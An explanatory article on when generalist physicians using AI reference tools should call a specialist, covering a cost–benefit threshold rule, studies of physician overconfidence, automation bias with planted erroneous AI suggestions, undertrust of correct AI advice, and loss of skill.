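The phone call costs a twentieth as much as the referral, but its threshold is only slightly lower because the harm from bad advice based on a poor summary offsets most of the saving. The option with the lower threshold isn't always better. With these values, the phone call reduces expected harm more when r is between 10% and about 15%, and the referral reduces it more above that. The physician can also phone first and refer the patient if the specialist is unsure.

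Stakes and complexity affect the rule differently, though physicians often call a case "serious" when they mean that it is complicated. High stakes raise L, which lowers the threshold. Complexity raises r, since the physician and the tool are both more likely to be wrong, and it may lower q, since the specialist may be puzzled too. Methotrexate dosing is a simple question with a large L, because taking a weekly dose every day can kill the patient. An odd rash that never bothers the patient is a complicated question with a small L.

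The effect of complexity on r can be large. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to some of the consultations and suggested diagnoses. Even with its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was wrong in about 43% of cases, and their list of up to three diagnoses omitted the right one in about 25%. The assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model, and the physicians could not order laboratory tests or scans, so error rates would probably be lower with a current tool in practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

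Suppose that r is 10% and q is 0.7 in a routine grave case, and that r is 40% and q is 0.4 in a complicated one. With L at 100 and C at 1, the threshold is higher in the complicated case (7% rather than 4%), but so is the expected gain from calling (about 14 units rather than 4). A specialist who corrects fewer than half of the wrong plans can still be well worth calling when many plans are wrong.

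The value of q depends on how often the specialist is right when the physician and the tool are wrong. That chance falls if the specialist types the question into the same tool. In the grave case without dangerous delay, halving q to 0.35 raises the threshold for calling from 4% to 8%, because the call is less likely to correct an error. The physician may not know that the specialist used the same tool, and may take the specialist's agreement as independent confirmation.

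AI agents that consult each other have a similar problem. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), language models in the roles of three relevant specialists each answered a medical question, then read a summary of all three opinions and could keep or change their answers. They agreed more after consulting, but their agreement became a poorer guide to which questions the system should hand over. Human colleagues may behave differently, but a generalist can still ask a specialist whether the advice comes from treating such patients or from looking it up just now, and if the specialist looked it up, which tool they used.

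### Estimating the chance of being wrong

The rule's weak point is that the physician has to estimate r herself. Meyer, Singh and colleagues (2013) tested how well physicians judge their own accuracy by giving 118 US general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. After each stage of information, the internists listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the decisive test results, they also said what help they wanted, such as tests, a second opinion, a curbside consultation, a referral or reference materials.

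| | Correct diagnoses | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 |
| Harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 |

Internists' accuracy fell almost tenfold on the harder cases, while their confidence fell by less than one point. More confident internists requested fewer tests. For harder cases, internists requested more reference materials but, according to CRICO, generally not more tests or consultations. Singh told the podcast that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". Today an AI reference tool would meet much of that demand for reference materials, and might make a physician even less likely to call a specialist.

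If a confidence of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, the internists estimated r, their chance of being wrong, at 36% on the harder cases, when it was actually 94%. On the easier cases they estimated it at 28%, when it was about 45%. With the invented values in the first table, most of these mistakes would not have changed the decision. Even the internists' own estimates were well above the thresholds of 4% and 17%, so they should have called a specialist whenever the harm could be grave. Overconfidence would have changed the decision only in an easier case with minor harm, where their estimate of 28% was below the 31% threshold and the actual 45% was above it.

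This suggests that physicians fail to call a specialist partly because they don't treat "fairly sure" as a one-in-three chance of error. The comparison is rough, though, because a confidence rating isn't exactly a probability, and a physician with the wrong diagnosis may still choose a safe plan. The internists also had less reason to ask for help than they would with a real patient, since nobody could come to harm in the experiment.

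Meyer blames the lack of feedback. She told CRICO that weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but physicians sometimes never hear what happened to a patient. A physician could write "90% sure" beside a plan and look up the outcome a month later. This would expose gross overconfidence, but it wouldn't measure a small r precisely. If 4 of 40 such plans were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24%, which includes both thresholds for grave harm.

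A physician's confidence can become a less reliable guide after she consults an AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, then reassessed them with an AI's output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look alone might have made them more confident. Either way, a physician shouldn't lower her estimate of r just because she feels surer after using a tool.

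Measured error rates are a better starting point. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

| | Final answers that were wrong |
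|---|---|
| All 736 answers | 17% |
| Physician judged that at least one source supported the tool's answer | 12% |
| Physician judged that no source did | 34% |

Opening the sources can therefore change the decision to call. An r of 12% is above the threshold for calling a specialist in the pregnancy case but below it in the eczema and arteritis cases, while an r of 34% is above it in all three. A generalist can't apply these percentages directly, because the physicians were answering questions in their own field and picking from a list of options. The tool also ran on Llama-4 Scout, a much weaker model than the best ones available now.

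Records of past referrals can give another estimate of r. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the referral diagnosis with the final one for 286 primary care patients sent to a single academic centre. According to HealthDay's *Second opinion yields different diagnosis for 1 in 5 patients*, the final diagnosis was the same for 12%, more precise for 66% and distinctly different for 21%. Under the rule, specialists change a plan with probability rq + (1 − r)e. If that probability is 21%, and q is 0.7 and e is 0.02 as before, r is about 28%. Someone found these patients' problems puzzling enough to refer them, so r is presumably lower among patients whom nobody thought of referring.

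The physician seldom needs to know her exact chance of being wrong. If an error would do minor harm, she can act without calling unless she thinks that chance is about one in three or higher. If the harm would be grave and a consultation is easy to get, the threshold is 4%, which is below every error rate in these studies, so she should call unless she has confirmed the decisive point directly. For the man on apixaban, for example, she has little left to ask about the dose once she has read the label, weighed him again and ruled out an interacting drug. Her estimate matters most when the harm would be grave and waiting is dangerous, but even then she can often avoid relying on it by phoning a specialist or starting treatment while she waits.

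### When to call whatever the tool's answer is

Some patients need an examination or a procedure that the generalist can't perform. In these cases, a better answer from the tool doesn't reduce r much, and an e-consult may not either. *Implementation of Inpatient Electronic Consultations During the COVID-19 Crisis* describes how specialists at the University of California, Irvine, converted an e-consult into a visit when they judged the case too complex and the patient needed a physical examination. A generalist who expects this should request the visit at the start.

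A physician should also call a specialist when she and the tool disagree on a serious matter. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, such as whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation, the tool is right 85% of the time, she is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% |
| Only the tool right | 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% |
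| Only the physician right | 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25% |
| Both wrong | 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% |

The physician and the tool disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the tool is right in about 65% of those. If she follows the tool because it has the better record, r is still about 35%, which is above every threshold in the first table. Rereading the source may resolve the disagreement, as it did for the apixaban dose, but if it doesn't, she needs a third opinion.

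When she and the tool agree, r falls to 3.75/67.5, or about 6%. This is reassuring for an eczema cream but still above 4%. The 6% figure holds only if she formed her view before reading the tool's answer, since an opinion she took from the tool adds no new evidence.

Another reason to call a specialist is that the patient is unlike those in the studies the tool cites. Trials often leave out people who are pregnant, on dialysis or living with a transplant, so the tool's citations and their quality grade are a poor guide to how reliable its answer is for such a patient. A specialist has probably treated similar patients or may know someone who has.

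No one has tested this guidance as a complete rule with real patients. The reasons for calling a specialist in these situations come from the arithmetic and from the limits of a written answer.

### What to send the specialist

Specialists list what they want to know in the forms they write for their colleagues. In *Asking the Right Questions*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 145 templates that Stanford specialists wrote for e-consults in 20 specialties. Each template covers a common problem and lists the required and optional information, such as key history, medications, laboratory results and other illnesses. The templates contain 8 items on average, and the neurology templates average nearly 12.

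A written request has to be more complete than a phone call, because a specialist on the phone can ask for whatever is missing. Some services, including the Dutch one described earlier, don't allow follow-up questions at all. Suppose that the man on apixaban now needs itraconazole, the antifungal drug that the label says to avoid with his dose. A good request might read:

> Should I change this man's blood thinner or his antifungal? He is 82, with atrial fibrillation and no previous stroke or major bleeding. He weighed 58 kg today, and his creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL last week. He takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day and no other regular medicines. He needs itraconazole for a fungal lung infection, but the apixaban label advises against combining the two at this dose. I am inclined to switch him to warfarin with frequent blood tests. He is stable, but I would like to start the antifungal by Friday.

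This request opens with a specific question, which physicians interviewed in *Education Research* said they wanted. It includes the dates of the measurements and the absence of bleeding, which the specialist would otherwise have to look up or assume. It also gives the generalist's plan and a deadline, so the specialist can correct the plan and judge how soon to reply.

Whether to tell the specialist the AI tool's answer is harder to decide. The specialist might spot a mistake in it at once, but might also be swayed by it and give a less independent opinion. A reasonable compromise is to leave the answer out of the first message and mention it if the specialist's advice differs, which takes only a few seconds on the phone.

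AI can help write the consultation request, but the physician should shorten its draft. McCoy and colleagues asked language models to write request templates given only a specialty and a condition. OpenAI's o3 covered 92.2% of the items in the specialists' templates, but its templates were about 2.6 times as long. When the researchers kept only as many of its top-ranked items as the specialists had listed, coverage fell to 60.4%. Kimi K2, an open model, did best under this limit, at 69.5%. The models did much better in nephrology, where laboratory results matter most, than in psychiatry, which depends more on the patient's story.

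The specialists' own lists may be too short. When physicians reviewed o3's templates for 20 new topics, they rated an average of 18 items per template as necessary, more than twice the average number in Stanford's templates. The physicians may have noticed useful questions that Stanford's templates omit, or they may have found it hard to call a sensible question unnecessary after reading it. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing the important questions.

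### How fast e-consults are and how many referrals they avoid

Response times determine much of C, and they vary widely. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 studies, mostly from the United States and Canada. Across studies, the median time to a reply ranged from 1 hour to 39 days, and the median wait to see a specialist in person ranged from 7 hours to 107 days. Specialists took a median of 5 to 15 minutes to answer in the studies that reported this, so an e-consult is a small burden on the specialist as well as the patient.

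In the later Dutch study, Peeters and colleagues also compared departments. They counted a referral as avoided if the general practitioner would otherwise have referred the patient and the hospital didn't see the patient within six months. They counted a referral as extra if the hospital did see a patient whom the practitioner had not planned to refer.

| Department | Avoided referrals, share of e-consults | Extra referrals, share of e-consults |
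|---|---|---|
| Urology | 49.0% | 8.2% |
| Neurology | 37.1% | 12.4% |
| Orthopaedics | 35.6% | 10.8% |
| Pulmonology | 34.9% | 15.6% |
| General surgery | 34.3% | 13.1% |
| Paediatrics | 32.6% | 11.0% |

Avoiding a referral isn't always a good outcome, and an extra referral may be the most valuable result of an e-consult if the specialist recognized a danger the generalist had missed. The study didn't follow the patients' health, so it can't show how often avoiding a referral was a mistake or how often an extra one caught a missed danger. When specialists advised a referral, the practitioners followed the advice in only 56.9% of cases.

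The review found a similar range for avoided referrals, 24% to 55% of e-consults, in studies that surveyed family physicians after they read the reply. Those surveys found fewer extra referrals, at most 8%, perhaps partly because a physician who fills in a form on the day of the reply can't report a referral she makes three months later.

The evidence that e-consults themselves reduce referrals is weak. Most of the 72 studies had no randomized control group, and Peeters, Reichel and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on avoided referrals as low. In a large Canadian randomized trial, referrals fell 6% more among physicians with access to e-consults than among those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

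HCPF, the state agency that runs Colorado's public insurance programme, reports more favourable figures. Its *eConsult Annual Report FY25* gives an average response time of less than one business day for 2024–25. Specialists recommended an in-person visit in 8.8% of e-consults, and in 89.9% they advised the primary care provider or recommended further tests. The agency counts those 89.9% as helping to avoid unnecessary visits, although some of the patients may never have been candidates for a referral. It also paid regional organizations to promote the service, which may have encouraged providers to send simpler questions.

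Even when specialists reply quickly on average, a particular question may wait weeks or go unanswered. In the Dutch study, one reply took 46 working days, and the researchers excluded 72 of the original 2,585 e-consults because the specialist never answered. Patients who went on to an outpatient visit waited a median of 31 days after the e-consult. The generalist should therefore set a date to follow up on the reply and tell the patient which symptoms can't wait until then.

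## When physicians follow wrong advice

A generalist who decides not to call a specialist relies on her own ability to notice when the tool is wrong. Researchers test that ability by giving physicians advice that contains errors and measuring how much worse they do.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, describes a trial they ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult ordinary medical resources and suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and they could ignore the AI.

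The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive sound suggestions throughout and another 22 to receive suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these three cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened over the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system blocks signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The suggestion cited a result from an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the case the physicians had received included no such result.

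Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the results.

| | Sound suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. For the leading diagnosis, the most accurate answer earns full marks and a reasonable alternative earns half, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

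These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half the cases in the second group contained none. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians in the second group lost about 23 to 28 points of reasoning score on each flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors affected only those who consulted it, they lost about 33 to 40 points per flawed case. This estimate is rough, because a physician who caught one error might also have stopped trusting the sound suggestions and lost points on the unaltered cases.

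Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the physicians' 20 hours of training made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't support that, because every participant took the training, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the training, access to other references and the freedom to ignore the AI were together not enough to protect these physicians.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed suggestions are worse than none. An American experiment from 2023 made that comparison, using an AI that reads chest X-rays. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to evaluate cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That was 11.3 points below their accuracy without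 AI.

Neither experiment measures the overall effect of using AI, because their AI advice was wrong in half of all cases and a real tool is wrong less often. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports what happened when clinicians saw an image-reading AI's actual output, including its mistakes. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing it and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so a physician can accept too many wrong answers and still do better with the tool than without it.

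Evidence from real practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, offers more reassuring evidence. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A program trained to distinguish assisted physicians' notes from unassisted physicians' notes did little better than chance, and the notes didn't differ significantly on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about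 overtrust, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

### AI advice compared with a specialist's

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians are more or less likely to resist wrong advice when they believe it comes from an AI system rather than a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from the United States and Canada. Each saw eight chest X-rays with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI system and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

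The label did not significantly affect how often either group reached the right diagnosis. Radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but relied on it just as much. The internists and emergency physicians didn't rate it lower.

Wrong advice harmed both groups, whichever label it had.

| Result in the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internists and emergency physicians |
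|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One wrong, one right | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Both diagnoses right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62%. These figures are upper limits on the overtrust rate because some physicians would have missed the diagnosis without any advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so it could not measure how many.

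Gaube and colleagues found that none of the physician characteristics they measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice. Physicians were less confident in their diagnosis when the advice was wrong, even when they followed it. A generalist who still has doubts after reading a tool's answer may therefore have good reason to call a specialist.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a randomized study of internal medicine faculty had a similar result in October 2026. Physicians adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought had written them.

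Some clinicians say they strongly prefer human advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They couldn't tell AI advice from an expert's, but 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs, so the clinicians may have attributed an answer to an expert because they liked it. The clinicians also only rated the advice and didn't have to act on it. Radiologists in the 2021 study rated AI advice lower but still followed it, so surveys in which physicians say they distrust AI don't reliably predict how they will use its advice.

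Experiments with labels leave out most of the differences between calling a specialist and asking a tool. The 2021 paper *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* notes that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and then discuss it. In the experiment, the advice came with the X-ray and participants could not question it. A specialist who is asked "Are you sure his kidneys are normal?" may reconsider, and may ask a question that exposes the mistake. A physician can also question an AI reference tool, but it may simply agree with her objection.

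Gaube and colleagues suggested that physicians might rely less on AI if it gave advice only on request. An AI reference tool already works that way. Physicians in the Pakistani trial also received suggestions only on request, and they still lost many points. Unrequested advice could be worse, but giving advice only on request is evidently not enough to keep physicians from following wrong advice.

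### Fluent prose and a good record

A nervous junior colleague who is guessing usually sounds unsure, but a language model writes wrong answers in the same assured, grammatical prose as right ones. The physician therefore loses a clue she uses to judge advice from people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. In a simple experiment, researchers could give physicians the same wrong recommendation in polished prose, in hesitant prose and as a bare statement, and compare how many accept it.

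Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians generally used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement deferred to it more, and explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when shown first. This deference helps when the AI is usually right, as in the American trial where physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored slightly higher.

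Laypeople seem more vulnerable than physicians to wrong AI advice. Digital Health Insights describes research in which participants were strongly inclined to seek unnecessary care or unsafe treatment after reading wrong AI answers, and attributes this to smooth explanations that sound complete. Physicians have the training to notice many such errors, but they have less training in questions far from their own field.

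A series of correct answers can be as persuasive as well-written advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
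|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every participant saw the 10 correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop. A physician who has used OpenEvidence daily for a year has seen far more than 10 good answers and has had little practice at catching bad ones.

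In an experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Physicians who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's were no more accurate overall. However, a physician judging a heart murmur has nothing to look up. If she writes down a drug dose and the tool gives a different one, she has a reason to check the label, which can settle the disagreement.

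### Citations that reassure

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical of language models because they couldn't see the evidence behind a conclusion. It concluded that physicians are unlikely to adopt an unexplained recommendation when the risk is high. An AI reference tool addresses this by adding references to every answer. This is an improvement when the references support the advice, but when they don't, the physician still loses her usual reason for caution.

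Opening the cited sources doesn't expose every mistake, because a tool can summarize trials accurately and still combine them into bad advice. For example, it might correctly cite four trials showing that a drug lowers blood pressure, but recommend the drug to a patient whose other medicine makes it dangerous. Ashoo, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, notes that there is little direct evidence on how often physicians catch errors in advice whose citations are all accurate.

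Showing physicians the evidence behind an AI's advice may do little to protect them when the advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray a biased model had used, which should have helped them notice that it had used the wrong parts. Their accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 61.7% when clinicians saw only the biased predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. Digital Health Insights also describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors tended to trust the AI over their own analysis even when they saw results that contradicted it. Citations may work better than highlighted areas of an X-ray, because a physician can compare the AI's claim with the cited text, provided she opens the source.

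Invented evidence can have the same effect, as the planted ALS suggestion shows. A physician who read that an electromyogram supported ALS might have assumed she had overlooked the result. She would have found the error by rereading the case, even if she knew no neurology.

### Time pressure

Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial on Jabbour's experiment, expected the usual time pressure of clinical work to worsen errors from automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in pathology. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers counted how often the AI's estimate led an expert to change theirs from one side of a 25% threshold to the other.

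In 560 assessments with AI support, experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so the changes introduced more errors than they corrected. The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). The overtrust rate as defined here must be higher, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right.

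Time pressure barely changed how often the experts followed wrong advice (7%), but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. The study had only 38 such cases, so it could easily have missed a difference in frequency. The errors may have been larger because hurried experts adopted the AI's number, while those with more time moved only part of the way towards it.

Physicians can less easily follow advice only partway when it concerns a drug choice or a diagnosis. If time pressure affects generalists, it probably discourages them from checking the advice, since opening a guideline takes minutes and reading the tool's summary takes seconds. But haste can't be the only cause of overtrust, because the physicians in Pakistan did much worse when the suggestions contained errors, even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no patient waiting.

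### A question outside one's own field

Physicians have the most reason to ask for advice on subjects they know little about, which is also where they find errors hardest to notice. At least a third of the questions clinicians asked OpenEvidence were outside their own specialty.

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, a language model recommended a large infusion of fluid for a patient with heart failure whose kidneys had suddenly stopped working properly. The advice can seem reasonable because dehydration is a common cause of kidney injury and is usually treated with fluid. But a failing heart may be unable to pump the extra fluid, which can then collect in the lungs. A cardiologist would object at once, but a physician from a more distant specialty might remember only that fluid treats dehydration.

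Several experiments suggest that people with less expertise defer more to advice. In the study of middle ear disease, otology professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. In the chest X-ray experiment, internists and emergency physicians got both misleading cases wrong more often than radiologists did. Wrong advice was also especially harmful when the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers of X-rays are known to overlook.

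The best evidence on primary care physicians comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). Nine physicians wrote plans for cases, then read an AI's recommendations and could revise their plans. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases and 7.5% of specialist cases.

In the specialist cases, the revisions doubled the plans' adherence to evidence-based recommendations, from 30.2% to 60.4%. The physicians also adopted the advice selectively. Nine people are too few for precise estimates, but the result makes sense, because a physician who knows a case is beyond her expertise should give more weight to a better-informed source. The same willingness to revise makes her more likely to follow wrong advice when that source makes a mistake. None of these experiments gave the same physicians wrong advice both inside and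 outside their own field, which would measure the difference directly.

Inexperience has a similar effect to unfamiliarity. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which suggests that trusting the tool on small matters and reading more carefully on large ones is a poor plan, at least for juniors. A clinician who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error won't find it by reading more carefully, but might by opening the guideline or calling a specialist.

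### Loss of skill

Physicians who use AI for years may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge its answers, and so accept more wrong ones later. This risk is separate from overtrust, which concerns a single answer.

In a University College London study that Nonalgorithmic describes, Scarampi, Sachdeva, Tsai and Gilbert (2026) examined what people retain when they expect a reminder. They scanned the brains of 36 young adults while the participants looked at sets of pictures. After each set, they received a cue to remember the pictures for a test, forget them because there would be no test, or offload them because the test would come with a reminder.

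The researchers trained a computer model to distinguish remembering from forgetting in the scans. They then applied it to the moments when people had offloaded the pictures, and it classified 76% of these as forgetting. When people had to remember, a trace of the pictures stayed detectable in the brain until the test. When they offloaded or forgot them, it faded until the researchers could no longer detect it.

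The researchers consider this a sensible use of limited memory. A physician who never memorizes the dose of a drug she prescribes once a year loses nothing as long as the reference is available and correct. They also suggest that the small amount of activity that remains after the offload cue may come from people keeping enough of a memory trace to check the reminder. Nonalgorithmic applies this to medicine, arguing that physicians need something of their own to verify advice against.

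The study's conditions were very different from clinical practice, though. It tested memory for pictures over a short period, in people who had not already learned the material. A physician's knowledge of heart failure comes from years of study and hundreds of patients, and it may fade slowly or not at all. The long-term effects of offloading are unknown even for the people scanned in the study.

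The evidence of lost skill among clinicians comes from procedures. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that researchers had documented a loss of skill in endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. An endoscopist has to notice a small growth on a moving screen, and the AI points it out. A physician who asks a reference tool about a drug interaction gets a written answer and still has to decide what to do with it. The colonoscopy finding is a reason to look for a similar loss among users of reference tools, but it doesn't show that one exists.

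Students and residents face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. Bihorac describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2026) with fourth-year medical students in China. One group used an AI that answered their questions, a second used an AI that gave no answers but asked them to explain their reasoning, and a third worked without AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, every student tried to diagnose the same difficult case.

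| How students had started | Correct diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| AI that only prompted them to reason | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Students who could ask for answers did no worse than those who worked alone, which counts against the simplest version of the worry, but they learned less than students whose AI made them reason. The comparison rests on one case and one week, and the analysis included only 389 of the 496 students who started, so the ranking could change in a larger test. It still suggests that how a tool responds matters more for learning than whether students use one. OpenEvidence gives answers, and residents and fellows are among its heaviest users relative to their numbers.

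Nobody seems to have measured loss of skill in physicians who use AI reference tools. Nonalgorithmic proposes following residents through training and testing them without the tool at the start and the end. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not be enough, because residents who know less may use the tool more often. Random assignment would solve that problem, but it is hard to keep a free tool from half the residents in a hospital for three years.

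Nonalgorithmic also raises the question of how often clinicians check an answer, and whether they keep doing so as their trust grows. This should be easier to find out. If OpenEvidence records which citations its users open, it could compare how often a physician opens them in her first month and in her twelfth.

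## When physicians reject right advice

Undertrust can also harm patients, for instance when a physician dismisses a tool's correct diagnosis or leaves out a necessary test it recommended. It is harder to trace afterwards than overtrust, because the patient's record usually shows only the physician's own plan and not the better advice she rejected.

### Physicians who scored below the model

Concern about undertrust grew after a trial that is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US generalists an hour to work through up to six vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use ordinary resources such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the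 final diagnosis and the next steps.

Goh led a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which examined decisions about treatment and further tests. It included 92 physicians and five cases, and the physicians received the information about each patient in stages.

| | Diagnosis trial (median score) | Management trial (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
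| Physicians with ordinary resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians who also had GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with ordinary resources (2 to 30). Physicians would have scored much higher if they had copied a good GPT-4 answer.

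This result doesn't prove that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. The researchers refined their prompt over several versions, but the physicians wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had used language models less than once a month or never. Some may have received worse answers than the researchers did, or asked about only part of the case. The figure for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

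In the management trial, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points after adjustment (2.7 to 10.2), to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Physicians with access also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. The graders gave credit for good decisions and took nothing off for bad ones, so adding the AI's suggestions could raise a score but not lower it. Possible harm, rated separately, differed little: 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

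The type of decision may partly explain why the two trials differ. A physician has to give up her own leading diagnosis to accept an AI's, but she can add a blood test or a follow-up visit to a treatment plan without admitting that anything in it was wrong.

### Good recommendations left out of the plan

Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, who created the *NOHARM* test from real e-consults, also ran a randomized study in April 2026 with a much stronger model. Each of 101 generalists worked on six of the test's cases: two without AI, two with a chat window running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than without it.

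According to OpenEvidence, physicians who were free to choose their tools used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. These percentages correspond to 45 and 40 of the 202 responses in that condition. The company calls this a sign of physicians' trust, but familiarity and free access would produce the same result, and physicians can choose a tool without accepting its recommendations. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans.

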